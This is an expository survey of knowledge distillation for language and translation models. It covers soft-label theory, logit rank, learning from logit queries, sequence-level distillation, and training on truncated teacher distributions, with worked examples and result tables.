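Squaring the probabilities has the same effect as sampling the teacher at a temperature of 0.5. The student ends up at a total variation distance of 0.21 from the teacher, and more samples will not bring it closer. It would have done better without the extra information, because the ordinary loss on the same tokens leads to the teacher's distribution.

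The bias disappears if the teacher gives every label the same probability or is completely certain, so a test on such teachers would miss it. In Zhao and Zhu's worst-case simulations, the teachers were close to one of these extremes, and the faulty loss showed no obvious problem. With the teacher that put half its probability on one label, the error of the student trained with that loss stopped falling, while the other students' errors kept shrinking.

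Their remedy is to compare logarithms directly:

½(ln q_y − ln p_y)².

This loss is zero only when the student's probability for the sampled token equals the teacher's. How often a token appears changes the weight of its error but not the probability the student is trained to match. In the cup example, once *tea*, *coffee* and *milk* have each appeared, the student can match 0.70, 0.20 and 0.09 exactly, and the remaining 0.01 must belong to *sand*, even if it has never appeared. With a larger vocabulary, the sampled tokens' probabilities would determine the total probability of the unseen tokens, but not how to divide it among them.

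Zhao and Zhu prove that this loss reaches the SA/n rate, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the student can fit every entry in its training data. A smaller student can't, so training must trade off errors between tokens, and a loss based on squared differences in logarithms trades them off differently from cross-entropy.

### Students that share parameters across inputs

Zhao and Zhu show that their rates carry over to text if each prefix counts as an input and each next token as a label. S is then the number of possible prefixes, which is enormous even for short texts. Even the S/n rate for full distributions therefore guarantees nothing for any dataset that could exist. If read as a prediction, the theory would imply that soft distillation of language models cannot work.

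Learning from samples does work, because neural networks apply what they learn from one prefix to others. In the table, one row contains no information about another, so the student's probabilities for unseen rows can be anything. Real students are also usually pretrained, so they start with reasonable guesses about text they have not seen. Zhao and Zhu list both points as limits of their analysis. Their rates describe worst cases and don't predict how many samples a language model needs.

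Zhao and Zhu also sketch how the theory might extend to shared parameters. Suppose the probability of label a for input s is proportional to exp(φ(s, a)·θ), where φ(s, a) is a list of d known features and θ is a list of d weights that the student has to learn. If the features have bounded size, the total variation between two such models is at most a constant times the distance between their weights. They conjecture that the error in the weights cannot fall faster than √(d/n) with sampled labels alone, or d/n if the student also sees the teacher's probabilities for those labels. The size of the table would then no longer matter. If 1,000 weights could describe the teacher in the worked example, √(d/n) would be 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the table. The conjecture assumes that the student already has the right features, which a neural network has to learn.

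Mandal, Lin and Srikant (2024) analyze students with shared parameters in *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks*, but they count neurons rather than examples. Their student has one hidden layer and sorts inputs into two classes. The task's difficulty depends on γ, a margin that measures how cleanly an infinitely wide network could separate the classes. They prove that about 1/(γ²ε) neurons with soft labels, or 1/γ⁴ with hard labels, are enough to reduce the classification error on the training data to ε. For γ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 neurons with soft labels and 100 million with hard ones, leaving out constants and logarithms. Fewer neurons might be enough in either case, so the comparison is only between two guarantees.

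The difference comes from how far the weights have to move during training. With a hard label, more confidence always lowers the loss, so the student keeps increasing its outputs, and in the proof the distance its weights can move grows as 1/γ. A soft label gives the student a finite target, which it can reach by moving its weights a short distance.

Mandal and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST to decide whether a digit was greater than 4. The teacher had 512 hidden neurons and an accuracy of 98.34%. A student with four neurons reached 95.62% with the teacher's probabilities and 88.84% with hard labels. With eight neurons, the gap was much smaller, at 96.58% against 95.77%. The gap also narrowed when they removed the easily confused digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. The teacher's probabilities therefore helped most when the student was small and the task was hard.

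This result concerns what a particular student can learn, and its hard labels are true answers from the dataset. Each image had one label, so a student could keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident. With random draws from an uncertain teacher, the average loss is instead lowest when the student matches the teacher's probabilities. The large gap in neurons may therefore not carry over to students trained on sampled text.

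### Logit rank

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) measures how strongly the rows of the table are related in real language models, using a logit matrix. Each row stands for a history, such as "She poured a cup of". Each column stands for a possible continuation, called a future, followed by one more token. The entry for the future "tea and" and the token *milk* is the model's logit for *milk* after "She poured a cup of tea and", shifted so that the logits for all tokens at that point average zero. A row that covers all futures contains everything needed to generate text after its history.

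The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rows from which weighted sums can produce all the others. A model has logit rank d if no logit matrix built from it has a rank above d. Golowich and his co-authors prove that a model has this property exactly when it can be written as a simple model that keeps a running list of d numbers, which summarizes everything in the history that affects the rest of the text, however long the history is. The next token's logits are a linear function of the list, and each new token multiplies the list by a matrix.

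The logits for a single next token have limited rank because a language model computes them from an internal vector much shorter than the vocabulary. The rank over longer futures doesn't have this limit, and could in principle grow exponentially with their length. Golowich and colleagues tested five trained models from the OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba families, with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. They used up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, and kept 50 tokens for each future.

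All the models had approximately, but not exactly, low rank. The matrix's singular values, which measure how much each additional dimension contributes, fell as a power of their position in the list. If they fall faster than the power −½, a fixed rank is enough for a given relative accuracy however large the matrix is, but if they fall more slowly, the required rank grows with the matrix. The exponent was just below −½ for most of the matrices, and it was −0.536 for OLMo-7b. For an untrained copy of OLMo-1b it was −0.374, so the structure comes from training.

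A further experiment shows how closely a model's rows are related. Golowich and colleagues took 50 snippets from Wikipedia as prompts for OLMo-1b, and approximated the row for each as a weighted sum of the rows for 40,000 nonsense prompts made of shuffled tokens. They then generated 15-token continuations using only the model's logits on the nonsense prompts. The resulting next-token probabilities were closer to OLMo-1b's own probabilities for the real prompt than those of an earlier checkpoint, saved at the end of the main training stage, were. Finding the weights did require logits for the real prompt followed by shuffled futures. Even so, the result contradicts the assumption in Zhao and Zhu's table that knowing the teacher's behavior on one input doesn't help predict its behavior on another.

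### Information that samples contain but learners can't extract

Golowich and colleagues show that a low-rank teacher isn't always easy to learn, even though a model of rank d has far fewer numbers to estimate than a table. For some models of rank 2, the samples contain enough information to learn the teacher, but the computation probably can't be done in any reasonable amount of time.

One example is the noisy parity problem, in which a teacher with two tokens, 0 and 1, writes k random bits followed by one final bit. The 1s in a hidden string of k bits mark the positions that count. If those positions contain an even number of 1s, the final bit should be 0, and otherwise it should be 1. The teacher follows this rule with a fixed probability, say 90%, and writes the opposite bit the rest of the time. If the hidden string is 1011, positions one, three and four count. After 1101, two of those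 positions contain a 1, so the final bit is 0 with 90% probability.

At any point in the text, the history affects the future only through whether the count so far is even or odd. Each history of a given length therefore has one of two possible rows in the logit matrix, so its rank is at most 2.

With a modest number of samples, a learner with unlimited time could find the hidden string by trying every candidate and keeping the one that correctly predicts the final bit most often. The true string is right 90% of the time, while any other string is right only half the time. For k = 1,000, there are about 10³⁰¹ candidates, but after 10,000 samples the chance that any wrong one scores as well as the true one is negligible.

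No practical shortcut is known. Without noise, each sample would be a linear equation for the hidden string, and a computer could solve 1,000 or so of them in moments by elimination. With 10% noise, the chance that 1,000 samples contain no errors is about 2 in 10⁴⁶, and a few wrong equations make the solution wrong. A student can't improve its guess gradually either, because a guess that is wrong in just one position predicts the final bit no better than a coin flip.

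Cryptographers rely on the assumption that no algorithm can solve this problem in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of k. Golowich and colleagues prove that if this assumption holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all models of low logit rank from samples alone. In the example, a student that learned everything except the hidden string would output random final bits, and its total variation distance from the teacher would be 0.4.

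The teacher's full probabilities remove this difficulty. Just before the final bit, they are either (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9), which reveals the correct parity without noise. Slightly more than 1,000 ordinary samples with these distributions give a system of equations that elimination can solve. The probability of the sampled final bit alone would also be enough, since a value of 0.1 shows that the bit breaks the rule. For this teacher, one extra number per text makes an infeasible problem easy, a much larger difference than any in Zhao and Zhu's rates.

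A neural network still might not learn the rule. Elimination is a special method for linear equations, while a network trained by gradient descent gets no credit for a nearly correct guess at the string, with or without noise. The example separates all three questions about a teacher's information. The samples contain the hidden string, but no known efficient learner can extract it from them, and a given student may fail to find it even when the teacher's probabilities make it easy to find.

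Noisy parities are also very different from ordinary text, which language models learn a great deal from during pretraining. The result rules out a general guarantee for learning from samples, but it doesn't imply that information about a typical teacher is this hard to recover from its samples.

### Learning by asking for logits

If samples alone can't support a general guarantee, a learner needs another kind of access, such as logit queries. In each query, the learner chooses any prefix and receives the teacher's logits for every possible next token. This offers more than soft distillation on the teacher's texts, because the learner can also query prefixes that the teacher would rarely write. For the noisy parity, the learner could recover the hidden string with k queries, each using a text with a single 1 in a different position.

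*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, December 2025) proves that a polynomial-time algorithm can use logit queries to build a copy of the teacher that can be sampled efficiently. If the teacher is close enough to low rank, the total variation distance between the copy and the teacher, measured over whole texts, is small. The same three researchers had proved a similar result in October for teachers whose rank is exactly d, but no real language model meets that condition.

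The algorithm builds a compressed version of the logit matrix. At each position in the text, it chooses a limited set of histories as a basis and a limited set of futures for comparing them. It then draws texts from the teacher and tries to express each new history as a weighted sum of the basis. If the sum predicts the wrong logits for some future, the algorithm adds that future to its set and starts again. In a space of d dimensions, this can happen only roughly d times per position before no new directions remain. To stop small errors from growing exponentially along the text, the algorithm recalculates the weights for all positions together and limits their size.

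Samples could not replace the queries here, because the algorithm needs the logits of tokens that almost never occur. Golowich and colleagues illustrate this with two distributions over two tokens, one with logits (40, 0) and the other with logits (40, 20). The second token has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ in the first distribution and 2 × 10⁻⁹ in the second, so a million samples from either would almost certainly contain only the first token. But if a weighted sum divides both sets of logits by 40, the probabilities become (0.73, 0.27) and (0.62, 0.38), which are clearly different. Dark knowledge is hidden from samples in the same way, and dividing the logits by 40 is the same as raising the temperature to 40.

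Polynomial time doesn't mean practical. For texts of L tokens, a vocabulary of V tokens and a total variation of ε, the bound on the number of queries is roughly

L¹³d⁴V/ε⁴.

With L = 100, d = 100, V = 100,000 and ε = 0.1, the bound comes to 10⁴³ queries. It may be far from the best possible, and a simpler version of the algorithm is feasible for small models. Golowich and colleagues ran such a version on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories, and obtained a copy of rank 4,000. The copy wrote readable but odd sentences, including one about a baby bear who "was very upset, but he still soundly looked down the newspaper".

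In practice, logit queries are also mostly limited to teachers with open weights. Golowich and colleagues write that many commercial interfaces support them, but OpenAI's never returns the full set of logits.

The theorem differs most from real models in its rank condition. No real teacher has an exact low rank, so the theorem allows an average error in the logits when a matrix of rank d replaces the true one. This error must be at most 1/d^C for some sufficiently large constant C. Golowich and colleagues measured the error for OLMo2-1b, using 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures of up to 20 tokens each, and found that it fell only as about d^−0.1. The error hardly changed when they used smaller parts of the matrix, which suggests that it would also stay about the same for larger ones.

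At that rate, going from rank 5 to rank 500 reduces the error by only 37%, and halving the error takes about 1,000 times the rank. If C were just 1, doubling the rank would halve the error. Golowich and colleagues describe their assumption as matching real models except for this exponent, but the guarantee depends on that exponent. As measured, OLMo2-1b does not satisfy the theorem's condition, so there is still no proof that a learner could efficiently copy a model like it, even with unrestricted access to its logits.

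## Training on whole teacher outputs

Sequence-level distillation, or training on a teacher's complete outputs, began in machine translation, where the student was usually trained on one high-probability translation of each sentence. These translations contain almost no information about how the teacher divides its probability among the alternatives, yet students trained on them often translated better than students trained on the teacher's probabilities.

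### From single words to whole translations

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, set out to compress large translation models. They started with soft distillation at each word of a human translation. The teacher and the student both see the source sentence and the first n − 1 words of the human translation, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for word n:

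−Σₙ Σᵢ pₙ(i) ln qₙ(i).

Here pₙ and qₙ are the teacher's and the student's distributions at position n, and i indexes the vocabulary. Kim and Rush called this word-level distillation and weighted it equally with the ordinary loss on the human translation.

The word-level loss covers only prefixes that a human translator wrote. In use, a student continues its own text, and one wrong word can lead to more. Kim and Rush therefore wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities for whole translations y of a source sentence x:

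−Σ p(y|x) ln q(y|x).

This sum runs over every possible translation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 words, so no computer can add them up. Kim and Rush noted that random samples from the teacher would estimate the sum, but they used a cruder approximation, treating the teacher as if it assigned all its probability to its most probable translation, ŷ. That leaves one term, −ln q(ŷ|x), which is the ordinary training loss with the teacher's translation in place of the human one.

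Finding the most probable translation exactly is also infeasible, so Kim and Rush approximated it with beam search. With a beam of five, the program keeps five partial translations at a time, extends each with every possible next word, and keeps the five most probable results. When the translations are complete, the most probable one becomes the student's target. Greedy decoding is the same procedure with a beam of one.

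The main experiment used 4 million English–German sentence pairs, a teacher with 221 million parameters and a student with 84 million. The scores are in BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

| Model | BLEU, greedy decoding | BLEU, beam search | Perplexity | Probability of its own greedy translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 17.7 | 19.5 | 6.7 | 1.3% |
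| Student without distillation | 14.7 | 17.6 | 8.2 | 0.9% |
| Word-level | 15.4 | 17.7 | 8.0 | 1.0% |
| Sequence-level | 18.9 | 19.0 | 22.7 | 16.9% |
| Both | 18.7 | 18.9 | 10.9 | 4.1% |

Sequence-level training improved greedy decoding by 4.2 points, compared with 0.7 for word-level training. With greedy decoding, the sequence-level student beat its teacher. It also translated about ten times as many words per second as the teacher did with beam search, at similar quality. These recurrent networks are now of historical interest, but the pattern of results has influenced later work in the field.

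The word-level student learned from human text with the teacher's probabilities, while the sequence-level student learned from the teacher's text without them, so the two differ in both text and probabilities. The "both" row separates these factors, since that student learned from the teacher's text and its probabilities at each word. Adding the probabilities did not raise BLEU for this student, but it did for smaller ones. A student with 49 million parameters went from 18.1 to 18.8 with beam search, and a Thai–English student with 8 million went from 13.4 to 14.2.

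The last two columns show a drawback that BLEU doesn't measure. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per word, measured here on human translations. The increase from 8.2 to 22.7 means that the sequence-level student's loss is about one nat per word higher than that of the student trained without distillation. It writes better translations but models the range of human translations less accurately. It also gives its own greedy translation 13 times as much probability as the teacher gives its own. Adding the teacher's probabilities to the training reversed much of this concentration.

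### The best translation and a random one

Suppose a teacher assigns a 60% probability to translating the German sentence "Er kommt bald an" as "He is arriving soon" and a 40% probability to "He will arrive soon". Beam search returns "He is arriving soon" on every run, so the second translation never appears, however many times the search is repeated. A student that fits this output perfectly is at a total variation distance of 0.40 from the teacher.

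A random sample is "He will arrive soon" 40% of the time, so one sample is a poor guide to the teacher's preference. Even with 11 samples, the majority is wrong about one time in four. But as the number of samples grows, the proportions approach 60 to 40, and after 100 samples their standard error is about 5 percentage points.

Translation models spread their probability over many translations. The five best translations that Kim and Rush's teacher found with beam search together had only 2.8% of its probability. Training a student on only the best one leaves out more than 97% of the teacher's distribution, including many translations that may be just as good.

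Hiding the alternatives can help a student that is too limited to represent them. For example, a student might choose between "is" and "will" and between "arriving" and "arrive" without connecting the two choices. If it learns from random samples, it picks "is" 60% of the time and "arriving" 60% of the time, so it writes "He is arrive soon" or "He will arriving soon" in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of cases. If it learns from beam search, it never makes this mistake. A normal student sees its earlier words and can easily connect two neighboring choices, but a small one may fail to coordinate choices that are further apart.

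### Why one translation can be enough

To explain their results, Kim and Rush proposed that a small student does better if it models only the region around the teacher's preferred translation, rather than using its parameters to model all the others too. The student's 16.9% fits this account, as does the tiny gap between its greedy and beam search scores, since a concentrated distribution makes the best translation easy to find.

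*Explaining Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation as Data-Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) gives a rival explanation in its title, that the teacher's translations serve as additional training data. More examples alone can't explain Kim and Rush's result, because they replaced each human translation with one from the teacher.

A third explanation is that students benefit mainly from learning the teacher's top choice. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, removed parts of the teacher's probabilities during word-level distillation. On English–German validation data, students scored 26.66 BLEU with all the probabilities and 26.76 with only the probability of the teacher's top choice. When the researchers moved the top choice's probability to the human translator's word and kept the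 rest, the score fell to 26.43, close to the 26.37 of a student without distillation. Keeping the top 3, 5 or 30 choices gave no clear improvement over keeping one. English–French and English–Romanian showed the same pattern.

Students with access to the teacher's other preferences, its "dark knowledge", did learn some of them. Their rankings of the five most likely words were closer to the teacher's, but their translations scored no higher on BLEU.

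Zhang and colleagues then tested sequence-level distillation, in which the student trains on the teacher's beam search translations. About 70% of the words in these translations were the teacher's top choice at that position. Training on only those words gave 26.83 BLEU, compared with 26.86 for training on all the words. Training on only the other 30% gave 2.36, while training on an equally small set of top-choice words gave 26.06.

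Zhang and colleagues concluded that the benefit of both kinds of distillation comes from the teacher's top choices. The evidence supports this for translation quality, although the word-level effects are only a few tenths of a point. Word-level training also included the human translations, which gave the students another source of variety. The 2.36 is partly an artifact, because a student trained only where beam search departed from the top choice got no training on the ordinary words in between.

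### When the probabilities win

If simpler targets help because small students lack capacity, their advantage should disappear as students grow. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this on four translation tasks in *Sentence-Level or Token-Level?*. The table gives the student's size in millions of parameters and its BLEU scores, first for token-level training on the teacher's probabilities, then for sentence-level training on the teacher's translations.

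| Task | Smallest student | Student of the teacher's size | Largest student |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 30.50 / 31.09 (3M) | 36.09 / 34.84 (38M) | 36.40 / 34.87 (111M) |
| English–French | 39.63 / 41.94 (7M) | 44.82 / 44.43 (52M) | 44.87 / 44.26 (140M) |
| English–German | 23.89 / 25.17 (28M) | 26.49 / 26.77 (83M) | 26.66 / 26.56 (146M) |
| Arabic–English | 28.66 / 30.21 (13M) | 32.18 / 31.15 (47M) | 32.37 / 31.33 (84M) |

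Sentence-level training did better than token-level training for every student smaller than its teacher, by up to 2.3 points, and worse for every student larger than its teacher, though by only about 0.1 points on English–German.

Sentence-level distillation also overtook token-level distillation when the text was noisy. Wei and colleagues deleted and replaced 10% of the words and shuffled nearby ones. In German–English, with a student the same size as the teacher, token-level distillation led by 1.25 points on clean text, but sentence-level distillation led by 0.55 with the heaviest noise. The lead switched in the other three tasks too.

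A last comparison changed only how the trained students generated their translations. With beam search, a German–English student of 3 million parameters scored 30.50 after token-level training and 31.09 after sentence-level training. When Wei and colleagues supplied the correct previous words at each step, the token-level student scored higher, at 34.16 to 33.50. The order also reversed in two other tasks, but in Arabic–English the token-level student scored higher under both methods. Small students evidently can learn something useful from the teacher's probabilities, but it helps them predict the next word of a correct text more than it helps them write their own.

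### Several outputs for each input

Developers who can query the teacher repeatedly can collect several translations of each sentence. *Beyond the Mode* (Galiano-Jiménez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared using one translation per sentence with using ten. The main teacher was NLLB-200, an open translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, and the students had 65 million. The translations came from beam search or from sampling from a truncated distribution.

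Sampling considerably lowered the quality of the teacher's translations. On English–Swahili, the teacher scored 33.1 BLEU with beam search and 25.1 with top-p sampling at 0.7. With one translation per sentence, students generally learned best from beam search. With ten translations per sentence, students learned better from sampling when there were 100,000 source sentences, but sampling had no consistent advantage with 1 million. The table gives the students' BLEU scores for 100,000 and 1 million source sentences.

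| Translations used for training | English–Swahili, 100,000 | English–Swahili, 1 million | Swahili–English, 100,000 | Swahili–English, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 from beam search | 26.2 | 33.5 | 22.9 | 34.0 |
| 10 from beam search | 30.4 | 34.1 | 27.9 | 34.5 |
| 10 from top-p sampling | 31.1 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 34.1 |

Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues tested whether the gain came from just one good translation among the ten. They used a quality-scoring model to select the best of each ten and trained a student only on those. It did about as well as a student trained on a single sample, so the variety itself was useful.

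New inputs helped more than repeated outputs, however. With a million training pairs, students trained on one translation each of a million sentences scored 33.5 on English–Swahili and 34.0 in the other direction, compared with 31.1 and 29.4 for students trained on ten translations each of 100,000 sentences. Multiple translations per sentence help mainly when source text is scarce. For Bambara–Swahili, with about 100,000 sentences available, training on ten beam search translations per sentence gave a nearly useless student at 1.2 BLEU, while ten top-p samples gave one at 7.7.

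Training on varied translations also reduced a bias that beam search introduces. If a teacher uses a masculine form 60% of the time for an ambiguous noun, its most probable translation may use that form every time. On a test of gender in English–Swahili translation, the teacher's accuracy was 52.9%, compared with 49.2% for a student trained on one beam search translation per sentence and 51.7% for one trained on ten top-p samples.

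The study does not show what students would learn from the teacher's full distribution. Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues left out untruncated sampling because NLLB's training had raised the probability of rare words, which made such samples poor translations. Top-p sampling at 0.7 always chooses a word that has a probability of 0.8, so even ten samples leave out the alternatives wherever the teacher is fairly confident.

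### Sequence-level training as a choice of divergence

Kim and Rush's original objective, before they replaced the sum with one translation, minimizes the forward KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's distributions over whole texts. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *f-Divergence Minimization for Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, place it in a larger family:

D(p‖q) = Σ q(y) f(p(y)/q(y)),

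where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t ln t gives the forward KL, −ln t gives the reverse KL, and ½|t − 1| gives total variation. Another choice gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two.

The choice between forward and reverse KL matters when a student can't match the teacher exactly. Forward KL heavily penalizes a student for giving little probability to text the teacher writes, so a small student spreads its probability widely, including over poor texts that lie between the teacher's good ones. Reverse KL penalizes the student for writing text the teacher would not, so the student may learn only a few of the teacher's outputs. Wen and colleagues attribute the spreading problem to Kim and Rush's method too. But the problem only arises with varied training text. Kim and Rush used beam search, which removes that variety,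 so their student became more concentrated than its teacher.

None of these divergences can be computed over all texts, but the chain rule splits both KL divergences into sums over tokens. Wen and colleagues proved that the Jensen–Shannon divergence also splits exactly, and derived an upper bound of the same form for total variation. This let them sample whole texts but use full probabilities at each token. They compared this method with sequence-level training on hard outputs, using students with four to six layers that had all had the same initial distillation. Higher scores are better.

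| Training | Text from data, BLEU | Summaries, ROUGE-L | Translation, BLEU | Dialogue, BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard outputs | 45.54 | 32.34 | 21.20 | 10.85 |
| Forward KL | 46.24 | 33.71 | 21.45 | 9.81 |
| Reverse KL | 45.63 | 33.92 | 20.46 | 10.48 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 46.85 | 34.03 | 21.91 | 11.55 |
| Total variation | 46.95 | 34.10 | 21.73 | 11.39 |

Wen and colleagues conclude that probabilities are more informative than hard outputs. Their students trained with Jensen–Shannon and total variation losses outperformed hard training on all four tasks. The forward KL student, which has the same underlying objective as hard training, did better than hard training on three tasks but clearly worse on dialogue.

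The teacher's outputs also varied most in dialogue. Among five sampled replies to the same input, 81% of the word pairs were distinct, compared with 23% for translations. A small student that tries to cover so many replies may write none of them well. Translations of the same input resemble each other, so training on only one of them is less of a handicap than the size of the teacher's hidden distribution suggests.

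### Teachers that provide only text

Developers who distill a commercial language model usually simply fine-tune a student on the teacher's responses. This is Kim and Rush's method, except that the responses normally come from sampling rather than beam search.

To measure how much plain fine-tuning leaves unused in a teacher's responses, Ye and colleagues compared it with their own method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), using responses from GPT-5-Chat. GAD trains a second model, the discriminator, to score the teacher's response to a prompt higher than the student's. The student learns by reinforcement learning to write responses that get high scores. Because the discriminator continues to train, the student can't exploit a fixed weakness in it. With a frozen discriminator, the student began writing extremely long responses after about 300 steps.

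GPT-4o graded the results on a scale where the teacher scored 51.7 for prompts like those in the training data.

| Student | Before distillation | Plain fine-tuning | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

GAD beat plain fine-tuning by 0.5 to 1.6 points. On Dolly, a set of instructions from a different source, fine-tuning made all three Qwen students slightly worse, while GAD improved them. Both methods used the same teacher responses, so the gap reflects how each method used the text, not how much information the text held.

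A student can earn a higher grade without copying its teacher more closely. The largest GAD student outscored its teacher. A fine-tuned student of the same size got a lower grade than the GAD student but shared more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat. In a toy experiment, a student too simple to match its teacher spread its probability over all ten possible outputs after plain training, whereas GAD concentrated it on a few that the teacher favored.

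Much of GAD's benefit seems to be available without a discriminator. *SODA* has the student answer each prompt once before training. After a short round of fine-tuning, it trains the student to prefer the teacher's response over that early answer. It matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test set, and trained ten times as fast. The comparison gives the student examples of its own outputs to avoid, which plain fine-tuning does not.

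### Estimating preferences from repeated outputs

Developers can also sample the teacher repeatedly to estimate the probabilities it doesn't provide. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniOPD*, did this for on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. Estimating every next token from samples would take far too many queries, and a teacher with a different tokenizer might never produce the student's exact token. OmniOPD therefore compares longer passages:

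1. The student writes a solution to a problem, and the program finds the ten tokens where the student was most uncertain.
2. Around each one, it marks off a chunk of 50 tokens.
3. The teacher receives the text before the chunk and writes ten continuations of its own.
4. The program rates how similar each continuation is to the student's chunk, from 0 to 1, for instance by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other.

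If k is the sum of the N similarity ratings, k/N is a rough estimate of how much the teacher favors the student's chunk. With only ten continuations it can easily be zero, and the student would then learn nothing from that chunk. Zhou and colleagues smooth it with s, the geometric mean of the probabilities the student itself gave to the chunk's tokens:

(k + αs)/(N + α).

With k = 3, N = 10, s = 0.8 and α = 1, the estimate is 3.8/11, or about 0.35. If no continuation resembled the chunk, the estimate would be about 0.07.

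The estimate then sets how strongly training raises the probability of the student's chunk. A separate penalty keeps the rest of the text close to what the original student would have written. Without the penalty, average accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 69.1% to 8.3%.

This loss uses the estimate as a reward, so minimizing it doesn't train the student to match the teacher's distribution. In the translation example, "He is arriving soon" would get a reward of about 0.6 and "He will arrive soon" about 0.4, if only exact matches counted. A student that maximizes its average reward always writes "He is arriving soon". Repeated sampling reveals the 60–40 split, but the student learns only which translation the teacher prefers, much as it would from beam search.

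Zhou and colleagues checked their estimates against the actual probabilities of Qwen3-32B, an open model. With edit distance and ten continuations, the correlation was 0.66 before smoothing and 0.72 after. Some of the smoothed correlation comes from the student, because smoothing mixes in the student's probabilities. Doubling the continuations to twenty, which gives the teacher's text more weight, raised the unsmoothed correlation to 0.67 but lowered the smoothed one to 0.70.

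Even such rough estimates were useful for training. The table gives average accuracy for a student of 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B.

| Task and teacher | Plain fine-tuning | On-policy distillation with the teacher's probabilities | OmniOPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-32B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 69.1% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 49.8% | 56.2% | 72.3% |
| Mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.5% | not available | 74.9% |
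| Mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.5% | not available | 75.7% |
| Programming, Qwen3-32B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 63.8% |

Using the teacher's actual probabilities worked better on programming, where Zhou and colleagues suggest that exact tokens matter more because code has strict syntax. It also worked slightly better on mathematics for a smaller student with 1.7 billion parameters, which scored 61.7% rather than 60.7%.

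OmniOPD's larger wins in mathematics are weak evidence that ten continuations convey more about a teacher than its probabilities do. The teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, scored 62.1%, ten points below its student. The same student reached 70.2% through reinforcement learning without a teacher, so much of the improvement may come from training on its own solutions.

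## Training on part of the teacher's distribution

Developers who run their own teacher can read its probabilities directly instead of estimating them from repeated outputs. But full distributions take up so much space that developers often keep only part of each one. Which part they keep determines whether the student learns the teacher's distribution or a distorted version of it.

### Storing a teacher's probabilities

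Anshumann and colleagues wanted to use distillation in pretraining, where a student trains on billions or trillions of tokens of ordinary text. Saving the teacher's outputs for that text in advance is convenient because the teacher runs only once, the outputs can train students of several sizes, and the machines training the students don't need memory for the teacher.

Storage is the obstacle to training on the teacher's full distributions. Anshumann and colleagues estimate that the distributions for a trillion tokens of text would take up 128 petabytes, assuming Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and one byte per probability.

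Earlier researchers saved top-K lists instead, with mixed results. One group kept the top 5% of the vocabulary, which would be 6,400 tokens per position for Llama 3. Another group kept shorter lists and found that distillation made its smaller students worse.

### What a top-K list teaches

With a top-K list, the usual loss includes only the tokens on the list:

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), summed over the K listed tokens.

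Raising the student's logit for token j by a small amount raises ln qⱼ in proportion to 1 − qⱼ and lowers every other ln qᵢ in proportion to qⱼ. Let P be the total probability of the listed tokens. Adding up these effects over the list gives the gradient:

- P·qⱼ − pⱼ for a token on the list,
- P·qⱼ for any other token.

The gradient for an omitted token is positive whenever the student gives that token any probability, so training pushes that probability toward zero. The gradient for a listed token is zero when qⱼ = pⱼ/P, which is higher than the teacher's probability. For "She poured a cup of" and K = 2, the list contains *tea* and *coffee*, and P is 0.90. The table uses the same student as before, with probabilities (0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05).

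| Token | Teacher's probability | Probability the student learns | Gradient from the full distribution | Gradient from the top-2 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *tea* | 0.70 | 0.78 | −0.10 | −0.160 |
| *coffee* | 0.20 | 0.22 | +0.05 | +0.025 |
| *milk* | 0.09 | 0 | +0.01 | +0.090 |
| *sand* | 0.01 | 0 | +0.04 | +0.045 |

Training on the list pushes *milk* down nine times as hard as training on the full distribution does. Overall, the list's gradient is 1.6 times as long as the full distribution's and points 29 degrees away from it. A student that already matched the teacher exactly would move away from the teacher, because the list would still push the probabilities of *milk* and *sand* toward zero.

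Anshumann and colleagues prove that, at a single position, no other choice of K probabilities comes closer to the teacher than the top K. After rescaling, the list's total variation distance from the teacher is 1 − P, or 0.10 here, and any other pair of tokens would leave out more probability. But a top-K list always raises the probabilities of common tokens and removes rare ones, so its errors don't cancel over many positions as random errors in different directions would.

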